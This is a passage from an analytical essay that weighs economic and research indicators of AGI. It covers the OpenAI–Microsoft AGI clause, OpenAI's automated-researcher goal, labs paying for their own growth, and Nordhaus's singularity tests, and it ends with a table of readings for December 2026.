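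The profit figure was a total, so OpenAI could have reached it over several years, and its systems needed only to be capable of earning the money. High profits can come from market power or a useful but narrow product. Alphabet made about $100 billion of profit in 2024 alone, largely from advertising, and nobody took that as evidence of AGI. Low profits don't rule out AGI, since competition between labs with equally good systems could pass nearly all the benefit to customers. Reaching the figure would be much better evidence that the investment had paid off than that the models were generally intelligent.

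In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A panel can consider evidence other than profit, but its members would still have to agree on what AGI is. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged.

Under the current terms, announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. If so, the two companies have lost their main contractual reason to decide whether AGI has arrived.

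### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a more concrete target for the company's own research: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) under human supervision. OpenAI also reported that it had met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

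That definition has no minimum success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Whether that makes them interns depends on how much failure a person would tolerate in an intern. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of that length needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

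The target for 2028 would be easier to check if OpenAI stated how much supervision the system may need and how often it must succeed. Another approach is to ask what a lab would give up to keep the system. The Rundown AI reports a survey that asked 101 people at OpenAI a question of this kind, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. The forecasters' Automated Coder has to be worth more than all of a lab's human software engineers, so by this kind of measure frontier agents still fall short. The question was also hypothetical, so respondents did not have to give up any staff.

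A faster pace of research would be better evidence. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this wasn't a controlled experiment, and compute was also growing, which would let researchers run more experiments even if their agents were no better.

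An automated researcher would be a major success for people who expect AI to invent whatever scaling lacks. But it would show mastery of only one occupation, in which code and experiments often give quick feedback. Whether it led to AGI would depend on what it discovered.

### Companies that pay for their own growth

Another possible marker is an AI company that can pay for its expansion from its own revenue. This matters to investors because, according to Wachter and Wachter, the hyperscalers risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment.

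A profitable lab can fail the test because it is growing fast. Suppose each dollar spent on compute returns $1.50 a year later, and the lab triples its compute spending each year. It spends $1 billion in the first year, $3 billion in the second and $9 billion in the third, and it receives $1.5 billion in the second year and $4.5 billion in the third. Revenue never covers more than half of that year's spending, even though each dollar earns a 50% profit within a year. If the lab slowed its spending growth to 50% a year, revenue would cover all of that year's spending.

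The opposite mistake is to assume that a self-financing lab is investing well. A lab can use profits from older products to pay for a new data centre that will never earn back its cost, as the hyperscalers could for years with money from advertising and cloud services. Self-financing shows that a business can survive without new investors, but judging whether the latest data centre was worth building requires the marginal figures. Self-financing is also weak evidence about general intelligence, since good coding assistants could bring in enough money to fund a lab.

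### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for evidence in the whole economy. By an economic singularity he means a point beyond which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate rapidly. His model uses the relation

growth in output = s × growth in effective capital + (1 − s) × growth in labour

where s is capital's share of income and effective capital counts a better computer as more capital. If labour is constant and effective capital grows by 10% a year, output grows by 4% when s is 40% and by 8% when s is 80%. When machines can easily replace workers, s keeps rising. Companies can also invest part of the extra output in more machines, so growth speeds up further.

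Nordhaus tested whether a singularity was near by checking whether capital could easily substitute for labour, whether productivity growth was rising, and whether official statistics missed productivity gains. He also looked for rises in capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, and information technology's share of the capital stock. He concluded that a singularity wasn't near. Even the trends that pointed towards one were slow. According to a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of his paper, capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year and would take roughly a century to approach 100%. One participant objected that the tests use relatively little data from a fairly short period.

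*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. If automated researchers suddenly made innovation faster, an earlier slow trend in capital's share would be a poor guide to what came next.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests, keeping those for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio might first rise as companies build ahead of demand, then fall as machines produce more. It drops the other two because they are too hard to measure regularly. The Lab added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, and had 12 in total on 1 July 2026. Two gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, including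 growth in output and in productivity. The Lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

Even the two strong results are weak evidence about AI. The Lab compares recent values with a range centred on the 2010 level, so an indicator can score highly by continuing an old trend. The Lab says this is true of both strong indicators, which are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets.

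The building boom can also affect the indicators before AI has replaced any workers. New data centres increase computing equipment, electricity demand and economic output whether or not their models are useful. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, as The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports. Productivity grew by only about 1.9% that year, slightly below its long-run average.

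Several years of output growth far above any on record, with no increase in labour, would be strong evidence that AI could do most work, but it would probably come too late to guide spending decisions. Ordinary growth wouldn't rule out AGI, because an AGI that could do only office work might leave construction and nursing much as they are.

### Readings in December 2026

The thresholds in the last column are proposals, apart from the $100 billion.

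| Test | Present reading | Result that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Models that differ only in compute | No public results for frontier models | The gain in odds shrinks over two further tenfold increases, on several unsaturated sets of tasks |
| Horizon gained per tenfold increase in research compute | About 46-fold if research compute grew fourfold in a year; no sign of diminishing returns | Less than 10-fold over a full tenfold increase |
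| Revenue per added dollar of compute | About $1.25 at Anthropic, down from about $3; probably diminishing, but above the cost of compute | Added revenue below all added costs for four quarters |
| Ceiling below AGI | Models fail on judgment and on Epoch AI's work tasks; no measured ceiling | Still no useful results after 100 times the research compute |
| $100 billion of total profit | Not met; OpenAI lost about $21 billion in 2025, and the clause seems to have ended | OpenAI earns the total, which would show commercial success |
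| Automated AI researcher | Not met; 35% success on four- to eight-hour tasks at OpenAI | High success on projects lasting weeks, with little human direction |
| Self-financing growth | Not met; Anthropic made a small operating loss and OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion by 2030 | A year of positive cash flow after all compute costs, while compute still grows |
| Nordhaus's tests, as updated by Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Two strong, four mild, six neutral; growth unchanged | Strong evidence in output and productivity growth for several years |

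The indicators point in different directions because they measure different things. Time horizons grew faster in 2026, while Anthropic's revenue per added dollar of compute fell. These could both happen if a lab is getting better models but paying too much for short-term computing.

### Fixing the budget and the date

Believers and sceptics could accept these tests if they agreed on the terms before seeing the results. They might choose a tenfold increase in a leading lab's research compute from its December 2026 level, and a deadline at the end of 2028. An outside evaluator would keep the tasks secret and have access to unreleased models. Both sides would agree on a maximum inference cost per task, so that a lab couldn't pass by running a model a million times.

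A believer might predict that horizons would grow at least tenfold and that experts would find half of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A sceptic might expect longer horizons on programming tasks but almost no useful evaluations. The sceptic's predicted result would support the believer's claim that scaling still improved models, and also the sceptic's claim that the improvement wasn't general. Both could accept it without changing their definitions of AGI.

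The test needs both the budget and the date. If it set only a date, a believer could blame failure on companies that spent less than they had planned. A budget alone might leave the test unfinished in 2040 because the last data centre had not been built. The two sides would also have to agree on which methods counted as scaling, or both could claim the same success.

The same terms could serve as a checkpoint for the larger claim about AGI by the end of 2030 and $1.3 trillion of spending. A poor result in 2028 wouldn't refute that claim, but it should lower the probability a lab uses in its stopping rule, perhaps from 5% to 3%. If a law or a financial crisis prevented the tenfold increase, the test would be void.
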